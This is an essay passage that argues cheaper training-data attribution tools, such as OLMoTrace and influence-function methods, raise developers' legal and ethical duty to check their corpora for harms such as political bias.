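If negligence depends on what someone could reasonably have found out, cheaper ways of looking should leave fewer excuses. A rule of thumb from American negligence law, which goes back to a 1947 opinion by the judge Learned Hand, makes the reasoning explicit. In a common modern form, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

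Suppose a check on a corpus costs $50,000 and would lower the chance of a $2 million harm from 5 to 4 per cent. The check saves $20,000 on average, so a developer could reasonably skip it. If a new tool cuts the cost to $5,000, skipping it becomes negligent. Skipping it also becomes negligent if the cost stays at $50,000 but a better check lowers the chance of harm to 1 per cent, which saves $80,000 on average. The harm from a political lean has no obvious dollar value, but the duty to check for one can likewise grow as checks become cheaper or more effective.

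*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a reply from one of the Allen Institute's Olmo models that appear word for word in the model's training data. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2, it searches the data from all training stages, which comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds. In one example, Olmo mentions that the Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair, and a click brings up a web page with the same wording.

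The program is fast because it uses an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. From each point in the reply, the program finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the corpus. It scores each run by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and keeps the runs with the lowest scores. Three tokens that each make up 1 per cent of the corpus score one in a million, while three that each make up 0.01 per cent score one in a trillion, so the program picks the second run, which is less likely to be a stock phrase. For a reply of 450 tokens, it keeps 23 runs, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the conversation.

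Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the reply. Small changes in wording can also make the search miss a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, on code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens but much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15, because each new name broke the match. Dispositions are even harder to trace, because they have no single wording to search for.

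Influence functions come closer to measuring cause because they estimate how a model's output would change if a particular document had more or less weight in training. Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens, but researchers are finding methods that require less computation. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a direction in the network's internal activity that represents a concept, instead of from a single sample reply. In tests on emergent misalignment and on real post-training data, their method performed about as well as classical influence functions and was much easier to scale. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that can trace style as well as facts, and reports that its results agreed closely with those from models retrained from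 scratch. Software libraries such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) now package influence methods for large models.

The estimates can still mislead. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports a preferred claim. A publisher seeking payment under a scheme like Lanier's would have a motive to do that, and so would a company accused of training on propaganda.

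Tracing is therefore easy for copied words but still unreliable for dispositions spread over many pages. So far, it has increased the duty to look mainly in the case of copied words.

OLMoTrace needs the full training data, so the public can use it on Olmo but not on models whose developers keep their corpora secret. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can expose copyrighted, private or toxic text. Developers therefore have an incentive to keep their corpora secret, since publishing them gives critics evidence and secrecy lets developers keep claiming ignorance. On Thompson's account, ignorance should not excuse a company that has the data, because the company is choosing not to search it.

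Finding the source of a behaviour helps only if someone can change it. Denton and colleagues endorse the view that transparency without the power to alter a system is a Pyrrhic victory. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should judge tracing methods by how useful they are for decisions about pretraining.

A developer can discover many of a model's dispositions without tracing them to pages in the corpus. Asking the model the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, for example, takes little effort and no access to the corpus. Developers therefore have a duty to examine a model's behaviour even before better tracing tools exist. They need tracing when they decide which pages to drop, repeat or balance with others, and nobody can yet trace most dispositions reliably.
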